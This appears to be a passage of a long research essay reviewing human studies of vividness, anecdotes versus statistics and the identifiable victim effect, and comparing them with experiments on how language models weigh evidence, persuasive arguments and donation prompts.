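Their main objection concerned experiments like the one on course choice. Besides being more vivid than a statistic, a case history is usually longer and easier to understand, and it often explains why something happened. If it has more influence, any of these differences could be the reason. When researchers changed only how the facts were presented, for example by using concrete words instead of abstract ones or by adding a photograph, people's judgements mostly stayed the same.

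Case histories often had more influence than statistics. Taylor and Thompson thought this was because people make poor use of statistics, not because the case histories were vivid. Bar-Hillel's suicide problem, which contained no story, supports their explanation.

Defenders of the vividness effect had two replies. The first was that the experimenters hadn't made their messages vivid enough. Smith and Shaffer note that many of the studies in the review manipulated vividness in questionable ways, such as comparing a recording with a printed text, and that most vividness studies never checked whether participants found the vivid version more vivid. This could explain why many experiments found nothing, but not why some vivid messages were less persuasive than plain ones, since a weak manipulation should shrink an effect, not reverse it.

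The other reply, which Taylor and Thompson themselves considered, was that vividness matters only when several things compete for attention. At a party or in a newspaper, people may notice a vivid story and ignore a dull statistic. In a laboratory, participants usually get a single message and know they are supposed to read it, so they attend to it even when it is dull.

### The effect of where people sit

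Taylor and Thompson contrasted vividness with salience, for which the evidence was better. In salience experiments, people attend to one part of a scene more than the others, and that part then has a disproportionate influence on their judgement.

The best-known examples are the seating experiments that Taylor and Susan Fiske published in 1975. Two people working with the experimenters sat facing each other and had a short conversation. Some observers sat behind one speaker, facing the other, and some sat at the side, where they could see both equally well. Afterwards the observers judged how far each speaker had set the tone of the conversation and influenced the other's behavior. Observers who faced one speaker thought that speaker had been more influential, while those at the side rated the two about equally.

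Everyone heard the same words, so this comparison is fairer than one between a story and a statistic. But observers who faced a speaker could see that person's expressions better, and those expressions may reveal something about who is leading a conversation.

*Effect of memory perspective on retrospective causal attributions* describes experiments that avoid this problem. People had a conversation and rated the causes of their own behaviour in it. Three weeks later they rated them again from memory. Some remembered the conversation through their own eyes, and others saw themselves from the outside. Those who saw themselves from the outside attributed their behaviour more to their own character. In a second study the experimenters told people which perspective to take, and found the same difference. The conversation was already over, so changing perspective couldn't have given anyone new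 facts about it.

The distinction between vividness and salience matters for the car buyer, who has both the survey and the story and can give more attention to one than the other. Each student in the course experiment had either the averages or the comments, so none had to weigh one against the other.

### Colourful details and the same facts

Later experimenters tried to hold the facts constant. In 1986 Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis had mock jurors judge whether a Mrs Johnson was fit to keep custody of her son. Everyone read eight arguments in her favour and eight against. For some jurors the favourable arguments came with colourful details, and for others the unfavourable ones did. One favourable argument was that she made sure the boy brushed his teeth before bed, and the vivid version added that his toothbrush looked like Darth Vader. Jurors rated her 5.8 out of 10 as a parent when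 the favourable arguments were vivid, and 4.3 when the unfavourable ones were.

This is a sizeable and nearly pure vividness effect. The study also showed vivid and plain arguments to the same reader, which is when Taylor and Thompson would most expect an effect. However, the details may have made the testimony more credible, since remembering the toothbrush suggests that the witness was there.

Shedler and Manis tested whether vividness works through memory, as the availability heuristic implies. Reyes, Thompson and Bower had found some support for this in 1980, reporting that vivid evidence had no immediate effect on judgements and mattered only after a delay, when people would have forgotten more of the plain evidence. Shedler and Manis found that vividness affected both what people remembered and what they concluded. But their statistical analysis, as Blondé and Girandola report, found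 no evidence that the change in memory caused the change in judgement. *The role of imagery in memory for descriptions of behavioral episodes*, a doctoral dissertation, is consistent with this finding. In one of its studies, people remembered more of the concrete information about someone's behaviour, but the abstract information had more influence on their impressions.

Collins and colleagues suggested in 1988 that the effect of vividness on persuasion was an illusion. In their experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but vividness did not change their own attitudes. The experiment that Blondé and Girandola include had only 33 participants, far too few to rule out a moderate effect. Still, their results are a reason not to measure influence by asking people, or a language model, which of two messages is more convincing.

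Frey and Eagly (1993) tested the idea that vividness makes a message more persuasive when attention is free to wander. They played people a vivid or plain version of a recorded message. Some participants knew they were supposed to listen carefully, and others could attend to whatever they liked. To their surprise, the vivid message was less persuasive than the plain one when people could attend freely, and a second experiment confirmed this. They concluded that vivid language can call up images that distract people from the argument.

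Smith and Shaffer thought the particular images caused the problem. One of Frey and Eagly's messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". A reader who pictures a foaming martyr will probably want to know if one is threatening their flight, but the message recommends against publicising such threats.

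In Smith and Shaffer's experiment on health messages, readers recalled an average of 6.46 arguments from the version with bloody accidents and about 4.2 from each of the others. For a second experiment, they returned to the topic of airlines and wrote six messages, which they gave to 288 students. Some messages made strong arguments and others made weak ones, such as the risk that panicking passengers would be sick on the airport carpet. Some were plain, some borrowed Frey and Eagly's imagery, and some used images that suited the argument, such as describing a prank caller as "a zit-faced Bozo". Students then rated the policy of not reporting threats on a scale from 1 to 9.

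| Version of the message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, images don't fit the argument | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, images fit the argument | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

The last column shows how much the quality of the arguments mattered to readers. Images that fitted the argument seem to have made readers more sensitive to its quality, and images that didn't fit made them less sensitive. Across all students, only the difference between the two vivid versions was statistically significant. Among students who don't much enjoy thinking hard, as measured by a questionnaire, each vivid version also differed significantly from the plain one. For students who do enjoy it, the quality of the arguments mattered about equally in every version.

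This effect is more complicated than the one Nisbett and Ross had in mind. In the weighted version of Bayes' rule, it resembles a change in b, the weight on the evidence, which can go up or down. The badly chosen images made the message less persuasive than the plain version when the arguments were strong, and slightly more persuasive when they were weak. An experimenter who used only strong or only weak arguments could have found either result, depending on which they used.

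Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, give another reason why vividness can help or harm. On their account, the effect depends on how favourable the available information is, so a vivid advertisement that brings unfavourable thoughts about the product to mind can make people like the product less. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they used a version of this idea to explain why vividness so often has no effect.

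### Forty-three experiments together

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them American students. They measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By the usual convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive value means the vivid message was more persuasive. They looked separately at attitudes, such as how much people liked a product, and intentions, such as whether people planned to stop smoking.

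| Experiments included | Effect on attitudes (95% interval) | Effect on intentions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 (0.18 to 0.43) | 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56) |
| Without the smallest experiments | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.34) | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) |
| Without outliers | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.27) | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |

Removing the outliers nearly halves the effects, though they stay above zero, and Blondé and Girandola describe the results as unchanged by these exclusions. The true average effects could be lower still, because the meta-analysis left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, which removes null results in particular. It also left out 30 of 57 eligible articles because the full text or the necessary data were unavailable. A standard test for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, fell just short of significance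 for both attitudes (p = 0.07) and intentions (p = 0.09). Values this close to the threshold are not very reassuring, though Blondé and Girandola conclude that publication bias is unlikely.

The meta-analysis also combines experiments that changed only the presentation with ones that changed the content. Effects on intentions were larger when researchers compared a testimonial with neutral information than when they compared concrete with abstract material. This is what we would expect from Taylor and Thompson's objection, although only five of the experiments on intentions used testimonials. The largest effect of all, 2.22, came from comparing a personal narrative with statistics. In two similar comparisons that measured attitudes, the effects were 0.12 and −0.08.

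Five of the experiments on attitudes compared concrete with abstract wording, the comparison that comes closest to keeping the facts the same. Their effects were 0.33, 0.30, 0.26, −0.11 and −0.46. The average, weighted by precision, is about 0.17. This is a rough figure from a few studies whose results clearly differ, but it matches the estimate that excludes outliers.

An effect this small helps explain why the literature looked so contradictory. The average experiment in the meta-analysis had about 176 participants. If the true effect is 0.2, an experiment of that size, split evenly between two groups, will produce a significant result only about a quarter of the time, so some of the null results were probably due to chance. But chance can't explain all the disagreement, because the effects varied much more than sampling error alone would produce.

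The meta-analysis gives weaker evidence about what causes the variation. It found larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message, which seems to support the memory explanation. But this finding rests on eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions, and the number of things people remember also depends on how many the message contained. Whether the images fitted the arguments made no significant difference, contrary to Smith and Shaffer's theory. But almost all the experiments differed in other ways too, so Smith and Shaffer's own experiment, which varied the fit directly, is better evidence.

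### When anecdotes beat statistics

People often have to choose between an anecdote and a statistic that disagree. It is useful to know which will sway them more, even if vividness explains little of the power of stories.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Traci Freling and colleagues found that whether statistics or anecdotes are more persuasive depends on how emotionally involved people are. Statistics tended to be more persuasive when involvement was low, and anecdotes when the issue was a severe threat, concerned health or affected the person making the decision.

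Freling, Saini and Yang, in *Involved but Inaccurate*, tested this with a problem very like the car buyer's. They asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. Customer satisfaction ratings favoured one policy, and a colleague's personal experience favoured the other. The researchers then made the decision matter more in two ways. People relied less on the colleague's story when the change didn't make them feel more at risk, but relied on it more when the change made them feel more vulnerable.

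The reaction to vulnerability is hard to justify. Freling and colleagues give the example of two drugs that prevent the same disease. If one works better, it is still the better choice for someone more likely to catch it. A higher risk is a reason to take the decision more seriously, and so to pay more attention to the better evidence.

A second experiment, with a different choice, had the same result and suggested that emotional engagement was responsible. Two more found that vulnerability had a stronger influence on people who think holistically, paying more attention to context, than on people who think analytically. These experiments don't separate vividness from content any better than the one on course choice did, since the colleague's experience and the ratings contained different information. Unlike the course experiment, though, they gave both pieces of evidence to the same person.

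### A human figure to compare models with

A reasonable benchmark for how much vivid wording affects people, when the facts are unchanged, is a Cohen's d of about 0.2. In Smith and Shaffer's experiment, where the standard deviation was about 1.7 points, this would be roughly a third of a point on the nine-point scale. The benchmark applies to people who read or hear one message and respond soon afterwards. The effect could easily be zero or negative when the images distract from the argument.

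Most of these experiments measured attitudes or intentions, so applying the figure to probabilities requires an assumption. If people's answers to a probability question have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an effect of 0.2 is 4 points, enough to move an answer from 50% to 54%. A detail with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 would justify the same change. Base-rate neglect is a much bigger error. In the 2025 rerun of the engineers problem, the average answer from people told there were 70 engineers was about 18 points lower than it should have been, given the answers of people told there were 30.

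There is no equally good benchmark for a story that competes with a statistic. This is unfortunate, because a prompt that contains both a survey and a story is more like the car buyer's situation than a single persuasive message. The size of the effect varies too much with the subject and with how threatened people feel, so a model's result would have to be compared with results from people who answered the same question. Salience needs the same comparison, because the seating experiments establish the direction of its effect but not a size that would carry over to written prompts.

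Cohen's d can also mislead when applied to a model. People's answers to the same question vary widely, but a model asked a hundred times may give almost the same number each time. Suppose vivid wording moves a model's answer from 50% to 51%, and its answers have a standard deviation of half a point. Cohen's d is then 2, ten times the human figure, although the model's answer has moved only a quarter as far as a person's would. It is fairer to compare the shifts in percentage points or log odds.

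## Stories and statistics in the documents a model reads

Someone choosing between a Volvo and a Saab today might ask a chatbot. Many chatbots answer such questions by searching the web and copying what they find into the prompt. The prompt could then contain both the owners' survey and a forum post with the brother-in-law's complaint, and the model would have to weigh one against the other.

### Which of two documents wins

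For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected yes-or-no questions on which websites disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on each side and took the most relevant passage from each page. Then they gave a model one passage for yes and one for no, told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer.

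A passage's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model's answer agreed with it. Each passage faced at least five opponents, and each pair appeared in both orders because order can affect the answer. If a passage faced six opponents and the model's answer agreed with it in 9 of the 12 contests, its win rate was 75%. The models included LLaMA-2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant, which are all several generations old.

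Passages that were easier to read or used a wider vocabulary did no better than others. The best predictor of winning was how closely the passage resembled the question, as measured by a separate language model. This held for every model except GPT-4, for which the analysis covered only 38 passages.

Wan and colleagues then had Claude Instant edit the passages that supported yes. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with this control, adding scientific references or making the text more technical, objective or confident either made no difference or lowered the win rate. Edits that tied the text more closely to the question raised the win rate, including one that only added an opening sentence stating that the text was about the question.

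"Relevance" here means similarity to the question, which is different from having a likelihood ratio far from 1. A page on either side could announce its topic, so the announcement has a ratio of about 1 and shouldn't affect the answer. The models' response to it was therefore a mistake, but it looks more like semantic leakage than like a weakness for vivid stories. (Another edit added a sentence stating the answer outright, which changes what the passage claims, so its success is harder to interpret.)

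It may have been reasonable for the tested models to ignore the scientific references. Claude Instant presumably made them up, since it received a passage and an instruction to add references. But the tested models had no way to check whether the references were real, and might have ignored genuine ones too.

### Numbers and quotations in search answers

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, studied how website owners can make their sites more prominent in answers written by AI search engines. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results and had it write an answer with citations. They then edited one of the five pages and ran the query again.

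The main measure was the page's share of the words in the answer, with earlier sentences counting for more. An unedited page had a share of 19.3%, about the 20% expected if five sources contributed equally.

| Edit to the page | Share of the answer | Change from unedited |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Make the prose more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
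| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Use a more authoritative tone | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add keywords from the query | 17.7% | −8% |

Adding statistics helped only slightly more than making the prose more fluent, which added no facts. In a repeat of the experiment, the shares were 25.5% with statistics and 24.4% with more fluent prose, each with a margin of about one point, so much of the gain may have come from having a language model rewrite the page. Quotations had a clearer advantage, but they are closer to testimonials than to survey data, so these results are hard to read as a general preference for numbers.

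The gains were smaller on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, where statistics raised the share from 24.1% to 26.2% and quotations raised it to 29.1%.

In one example, the editing model changed a page about robots and jobs to say that there had been "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade". The page's prominence rose by 65.5%, even though the added sentence gave no source and didn't define "robotic involvement". By including the word "staggering", the edit changed the emotional tone as well as the content.

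Later research has mostly looked for more effective edits. *E-GEO* (2025) tested fifteen hand-written strategies for online shopping on five AI search engines, and found that an automatic optimiser beat them all. Most of these studies keep the set of retrieved documents fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. That suits the question here, because it isolates what a model does with a page once it is in the prompt. But a page's prominence in an answer is a poor measure of its influence, because an answer can quote a statistic at length and still reach the opposite conclusion.

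### How far an argument moves a model

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured changes in position directly. They criticised Wan and colleagues for using questions whose wording could push a model towards one answer, since models tend to agree with the view a prompt implies. They took their questions from 107 debates on a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica and had a model reword each one neutrally. For example, "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?" became a choice between two stated positions.

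Even with neutral wording and no arguments in the prompt, the five models tested on all 107 issues leaned towards the "pro" side on 58% to 79% of them, which is a good reason to worry about how questions are worded. This lean is probably less of a problem for the editing experiment, because the question stayed the same before and after each edit. A strong lean towards yes could still have hidden an effect there, since a passage that already wins nearly every comparison has little room to improve.

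Arguments in the prompt often had large effects. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when given only arguments in favour, and opposed it 97% of the time when given only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always judged the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, unfavourably when the prompt contained only arguments against it, but only 6.7% of the time when the prompt included one argument in favour among those against.

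That shift resembles the buyer's decision to abandon a survey because of one story. It isn't necessarily an error, though, because arguments aren't observations, and one good argument can outweigh three bad ones. Models also tended to respond to the same arguments. The median correlation was 0.72 between models from the same developer's family and 0.51 between models from different families. Something about the arguments must therefore matter, but Triedman and Shmatikov did not sort them into stories and statistics. Doing so would be an easy way to learn more.

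### The nearest tests of a story against a number

A direct test would give a model an anecdote and a statistic that support opposite conclusions, with the strength of each known in advance. Such tests seem rare. Several studies come close, but each leaves out something important.

Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, had people debate GPT-4o on topics such as compulsory community service in schools. The model started on the opposite side from each person and moved towards them by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, while people's own opinions hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues conclude that personal stories were especially likely to shift the model. However, they report that a shift followed 40% of messages containing a personal story, 41% of those containing a logical argument and 40% of those containing an emotional appeal.

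These rates are nearly equal, and they are only correlations. People chose what to write, and one message could contain both a story and an argument. One participant described coming to love volunteering after the school required it, as part of a point-by-point reply. Another model labelled the messages, and a person who checked a sample found about 73% of the labels correct. The study still suggests that GPT-4o was no more resistant to stories than to reasoning, at least when the story came from the user, whom it may have been trained to please.

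*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares how people and models respond to replies written to change someone's mind. It classes statistics as logic, but puts personal experience in the same category as professional expertise and citations of authorities. A model swayed by anecdotes could therefore get the same results as one swayed by doctors' opinions.

Other experiments include statistics but no stories. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), statistics were the most persuasive kind of message with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on questions from medical research. With Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, a polite message worked better. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) reports that appeals to evidence changed the answers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini about 8 percentage points more often than repeating the claim did. They had no such advantage with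 smaller open models.

Some shopping experiments give models reviews and endorsements to read. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models choosing between Amazon sellers gave the most weight to ratings and price. *OptAgent* (2025) describes a model that judged a product less favourably because it had no reviews, although it was exactly what the shopper had searched for. Both results suggest that models give weight to aggregate data, since a rating summarises many customers' opinions. Neither shows how a model would respond if one angry customer's story contradicted a good rating.

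### The same facts in a different form

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured in money how much a sentence influences a model's choice. They showed a model two matched products, one with an extra sentence in its description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If this took a 10% increase, the sentence was worth 10% of the product's original price.

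When GPT-4o chose headphones, the sentence "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" was worth 1.3% of the price, slightly less than a neutral sentence. Calling the headphones the seller's best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers, was worth 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 pair. "Recommended by audio experts", which contains no number, was worth 19.8%. So GPT-4o did not favour a product merely because its description included a figure. The same recommendation from audio experts was worth only about 2% on a coffee machine, which suggests that GPT-4o took some account of whether the endorsement was relevant.

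These sentences differ in content as well as wording, but Buecheler and colleagues also tested pairs that state the same fact. GPT-4o would pay 22.3% more for headphones described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" than for ones described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", while Llama 3.3 70B would pay nothing extra. Replacing a percentage with a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o, even though nine buyers out of ten are arguably easier to picture than 90%. In a smaller test, the researchers rewrote one full product description twelve ways without changing its facts, and the value of its sales claims ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. Wording alone can therefore change a model's choice. But none of these comparisons isolated vividness, since the first changed whether the fact sounded like good or bad news and the rewrites weren't sorted by how colourful they were.

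A survey and a story also differ in form, because the survey summarises many cases and the story describes one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this difference with coin tosses, which have no striking details. They gave nine open models either a list of 64 tosses or a sentence stating how many had been heads, and then added 16 new tosses. The less a model's answer moved, the more weight it gave the old evidence.

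Suppose 32 of the 64 earlier tosses and 12 of the 16 new ones were heads. If we start with no opinion about the coin, Bayes' rule gives a 55% chance of heads on the next toss. A model that answers 62% has treated the 64 earlier tosses as if there had been only 16.

Depending on the model, the list of 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses, and the summary carried the weight of 9 to 151. Larger models were no more accurate. When a model first wrote out the counts as part of its reasoning, however, the evidence carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If the summary results applied to a survey of 64 car owners, a model at the top of the summary's range would give one more owner's experience less than half the weight it should have relative to the survey. A model at the bottom would treat the survey as if it covered nine owners, and would give that experience about seven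 times too much weight. A model could therefore be too easily swayed by a single case even if the case were not vivid.

### What models write and what moves them

Models seem to rely more on analysis than on anecdote in their own writing. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They compared the results with the students' own revisions, which followed the same expert feedback. The models' versions used more analytical and argumentative language and often lost the writer's anecdotes and examples, but they also contained roughly twice as much emotional language. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) finds that when models try to persuade people in ordinary conversation, they mostly use logic and evidence.

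This doesn't show how a model weighs what it reads. The human raters who help shape its answers may expect an essay to sound analytical. A journalist may open every article with a personal story because readers enjoy it, and still rely on survey results when choosing a car.

There is also direct evidence that a model's stated opinion of a document poorly predicts the document's influence. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate the credibility of single passages from one to five, the ratings had little relation to which passages swayed the models' answers. Collins and colleagues found a similar gap between people's ratings of vivid messages and the messages' influence.

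### How different this is from people

Wan and colleagues conclude that models judge evidence differently from people, because models ignore features of style that people consider important. But the human results came from separate research on how people judge websites, so nobody compared models and people on the same passages. When psychologists changed only the presentation of a message, people's judgements didn't change much. On this evidence, a model that ignores an objective tone or technical vocabulary may not differ much from people.

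The results on statistics are a better reason to suspect a difference. *ARGUS* (2026) finds that on ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to change their minds, arguments that are more like stories tend to be more successful. Models seem to respond at least as well to figures and appeals to evidence. But a model can respond to a figure without giving it the right weight. In the Jason problem, GPT-4o had the base rate in its prompt and barely used it.

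Few studies keep the information the same and change only how vivid it is, so the research on documents can't yet establish whether models give vivid stories too much weight, as people do. Nor can it establish that a preference for numbers is an improvement, since a statistic can be weaker evidence than an anecdote. Suppose the maker of a sleeping pill advertises that 73% of users slept better, and the figure comes from 8 of the 11 customers who wrote in. The maker of a useless pill could probably collect similar letters, so the figure is almost no evidence that the pill works. Now suppose one patient breaks out in hives within minutes of each of three doses, and at no other time. That is an anecdote, but it is strong evidence that the pill causes hives in that patient.

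## A named child against millions

A charity can ask for money by describing one person in need or by reporting how many people need help. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group described by statistics. Experiments on this effect resemble those on stories and surveys, except that participants decide what to do with money rather than what to believe.

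### Rokia

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers approached people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania. They paid each $5 in one-dollar bills for filling in a survey about technology, then handed over a letter inviting donations to Save the Children. One version of the letter gave figures, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. The other had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. People gave an average of $1.17 after reading the figures and $2.83 after reading about Rokia.

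The letters differed in more than vividness. Rokia's letter said the gift would change her life, and listed the food, schooling and medical care the charity would help provide. The other letter described the problem without saying what a donation would achieve, so a donor who cared only about results might reasonably have preferred to give to Rokia.

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already pointed out that identifying someone usually reveals something about them, and that people may be responding to this information. To rule this out, they asked for donations to Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, without revealing anything about the family who would get the house. They told some people that the charity had already chosen the family, and others that it would choose later. People gave more if the charity had already chosen. This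 is good evidence that identification matters in itself, but it is little evidence about vividness, because neither version contained a vivid detail.

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, varied both the number of victims and the amount of detail. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University that either one sick child or eight would die unless someone raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a drug. Some students also learned the children's ages, some learned their ages and names, and some saw photographs as well. For a single child, the average offer rose from 47 shekels with no details to 84 with all of them, and only the version with the photograph differed significantly from the one with no details. For eight children, the average offer was about 44 shekels both with no details and with all of them.

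The same sum would save one child or all eight, so a shekel given to the group did eight times as much good. Students who saw the photographs still offered the group about half as much. In a later experiment with real money, students who had just earned ten shekels gave an average of 6.37 to one child and 3.22 to eight.

### An effect that may be close to zero

These results have not held up well. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 estimates of the effect and found an average correlation of 0.05, equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.10. Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same studies, adjusting for publication bias, and estimated that the average was very close to zero.

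Maier and colleagues also repeated the experiment with Rokia and found no effect. The upper end of their 95% interval corresponds to a d of about 0.11, compared with a d of roughly 0.9 in the original experiment. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in a database of replications, lists their attempt as a failure.

A 2024 replication of Kogut and Ritov's second experiment also failed to reproduce its result. The 1,835 American participants imagined having $5 to give, and offered about $3 on average whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they saw names and photographs. They offered somewhat less only when they were told the children were Russian. The $5 limit may have hidden some differences, since in one condition over a third of people offered the full amount.

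Other recent work has found similar results. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that appeals about one victim did no better than appeals about many. In most of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a child did not make people more willing to donate, though it did arouse stronger emotions.

A fair human benchmark is therefore between 0 and 0.1. A model that gave the same amount after both letters would behave much as most people seem to.

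### Sixteen models with five dollars each

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave versions of these experiments to 16 language models from nine developers. The ten experiments produced 51,955 usable answers. Several of the models were among the strongest available in early 2026, though their developers have since released newer ones.

In the first experiment, the prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. The model then read either the figures or the letter about Rokia, without her photograph. To vary the wording, Raiyan used five versions of the figures and five letters, each about a different child. The model gave an average of $4.06 after reading about a named child and $3.79 after reading the figures (d = 0.223).

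The models differed so much that this average describes few of them. The table shows eleven of the sixteen.

| Model | Named child | Figures | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | $0.71 | 0.75 |
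| Llama 3 70B, base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B gave the full $5 every time. They may have had no preference, or the $5 limit may have hidden one. The limit could also have hidden part of the effect in Gemini 3.1 Pro and the larger Llama, which always gave a named child the maximum.

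Raiyan argues that training models to be helpful strengthens the effect, while training them to reason reverses it. The two DeepSeek models fit this well, because DeepSeek made R1 by training the base model behind V3 to reason. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B also reason before they answer, and both strongly favoured the named child.

### How many answers there really were

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Raiyan ran each text three times at a temperature of 0, where a model almost always picks the most likely word, and ten times at 0.7, where answers should vary. In the first experiment, the answers at 0.7 hardly varied. With 50 answers per condition, an average could be any multiple of two cents, but nearly every model's averages were multiples of 20 cents, as they would be if the model gave the same answer all ten times to each of the five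 texts.

At a temperature of 0.7, Claude Opus 4.6 gave $3 every time. At 0, it gave $3 to four of the children and apparently $2 to the fifth, in all three runs. Those three answers, out of 65 about named children, account for its entire lean towards the figures. The lean is only five cents and isn't statistically significant, but it has a d of −0.30 because all the other answers were identical.

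GPT-5.2 has the most negative effect in the table, but the effect's direction depended on the temperature. At temperature 0, the model favoured the named children by 40 cents. At 0.7, it gave every named child $3, and the reported average and spread imply that it gave the five versions of the figures $5, $5, $4, $3 and $3. This difference is highly significant if we compare 50 answers with 50, but falls just short of significance (p ≈ 0.06) if we compare five texts with five.

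GPT-OSS-120B shifted the opposite way, from slightly favouring the figures at 0 to strongly favouring the children at 0.7. Raiyan suggests that the random setting reveals conflicting tendencies within these models. But randomness should spread a model's answers out rather than move them all to a new value. The ten runs may not have been separate draws, for instance because the service providing the model returned a stored answer. The result for Kimi K2.5, the largest d of all, has another weakness because it rests on only 35 answers.

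If each model counts as one subject, the average d across the sixteen is 0.37, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.79. The interval is wide because the effect varies so much between models, and asking each model more often would not narrow it. These results therefore can't establish that language models in general favour named victims, although several of these models clearly did with these texts.

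Raiyan describes the pooled effect of 0.223 as about twice the human one, but it seems to come from only about half of the experiment's 3,726 answers. An appendix that covers all of them gives 0.24 at a temperature of 0 and 0.10 at 0.7, or about 0.13 overall, since he collected most of the answers at 0.7. Lee and Feeley's general average for people is 0.10, but he takes this as the figure for single victims and infers that the general figure must be lower. He also tested no people himself, so he compares models that read only text with people in other studies who often saw photographs.

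### Before and after instruction tuning

Raiyan's main evidence that instruction tuning strengthens the effect is a comparison of the two versions of Llama 3 70B. The effect had a d of 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned model, almost three times as large.

In dollars, though, the gap between donations for the named child and donations for the figures grew only from $0.86 to $0.99. Cohen's d rose mainly because the tuned model's answers were more consistent. The clearer change is that the tuned model gave nearly $2 more in both conditions. The $5 limit also complicates the comparison, since the tuned model might have given a named child more without it.

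The two versions also differ in more than one way. For example, tuning makes a model better at following a required format, and Raiyan could use only answers from which his software could extract a number. Base Llama 3 8B failed to give a usable answer so often that he draws no conclusion from its results. He acknowledges that several differences in training could explain the result of the comparison, so his discussion heading "RLHF amplifies the IVE" is too strong (RLHF is training on human preferences).

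A better test would follow one model through each stage of its training, with several wordings and no low ceiling on gifts.

### Reasoning before giving

Small and colleagues found that thinking analytically made people less generous to Rokia. In one experiment, people who had just done arithmetic gave her less than people who had just described their feelings. The task hardly changed gifts from people who were shown figures instead. Raiyan found a similar pattern in models, whose gifts to a named child averaged $2.84 after arithmetic problems and $3.35 after questions about feelings.

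He expected chain of thought to work like the arithmetic. Instead, asking models to think step by step raised d from 0.15 to 0.41.

| Instruction | Named child | Figures | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings and daily lives | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
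| Think about lives saved per dollar and cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Raiyan proposes that a model asked to reason writes a series of sympathetic sentences, each strengthening the next, which lead it to give more. He did not check this against the models' written reasoning, and says future work should.

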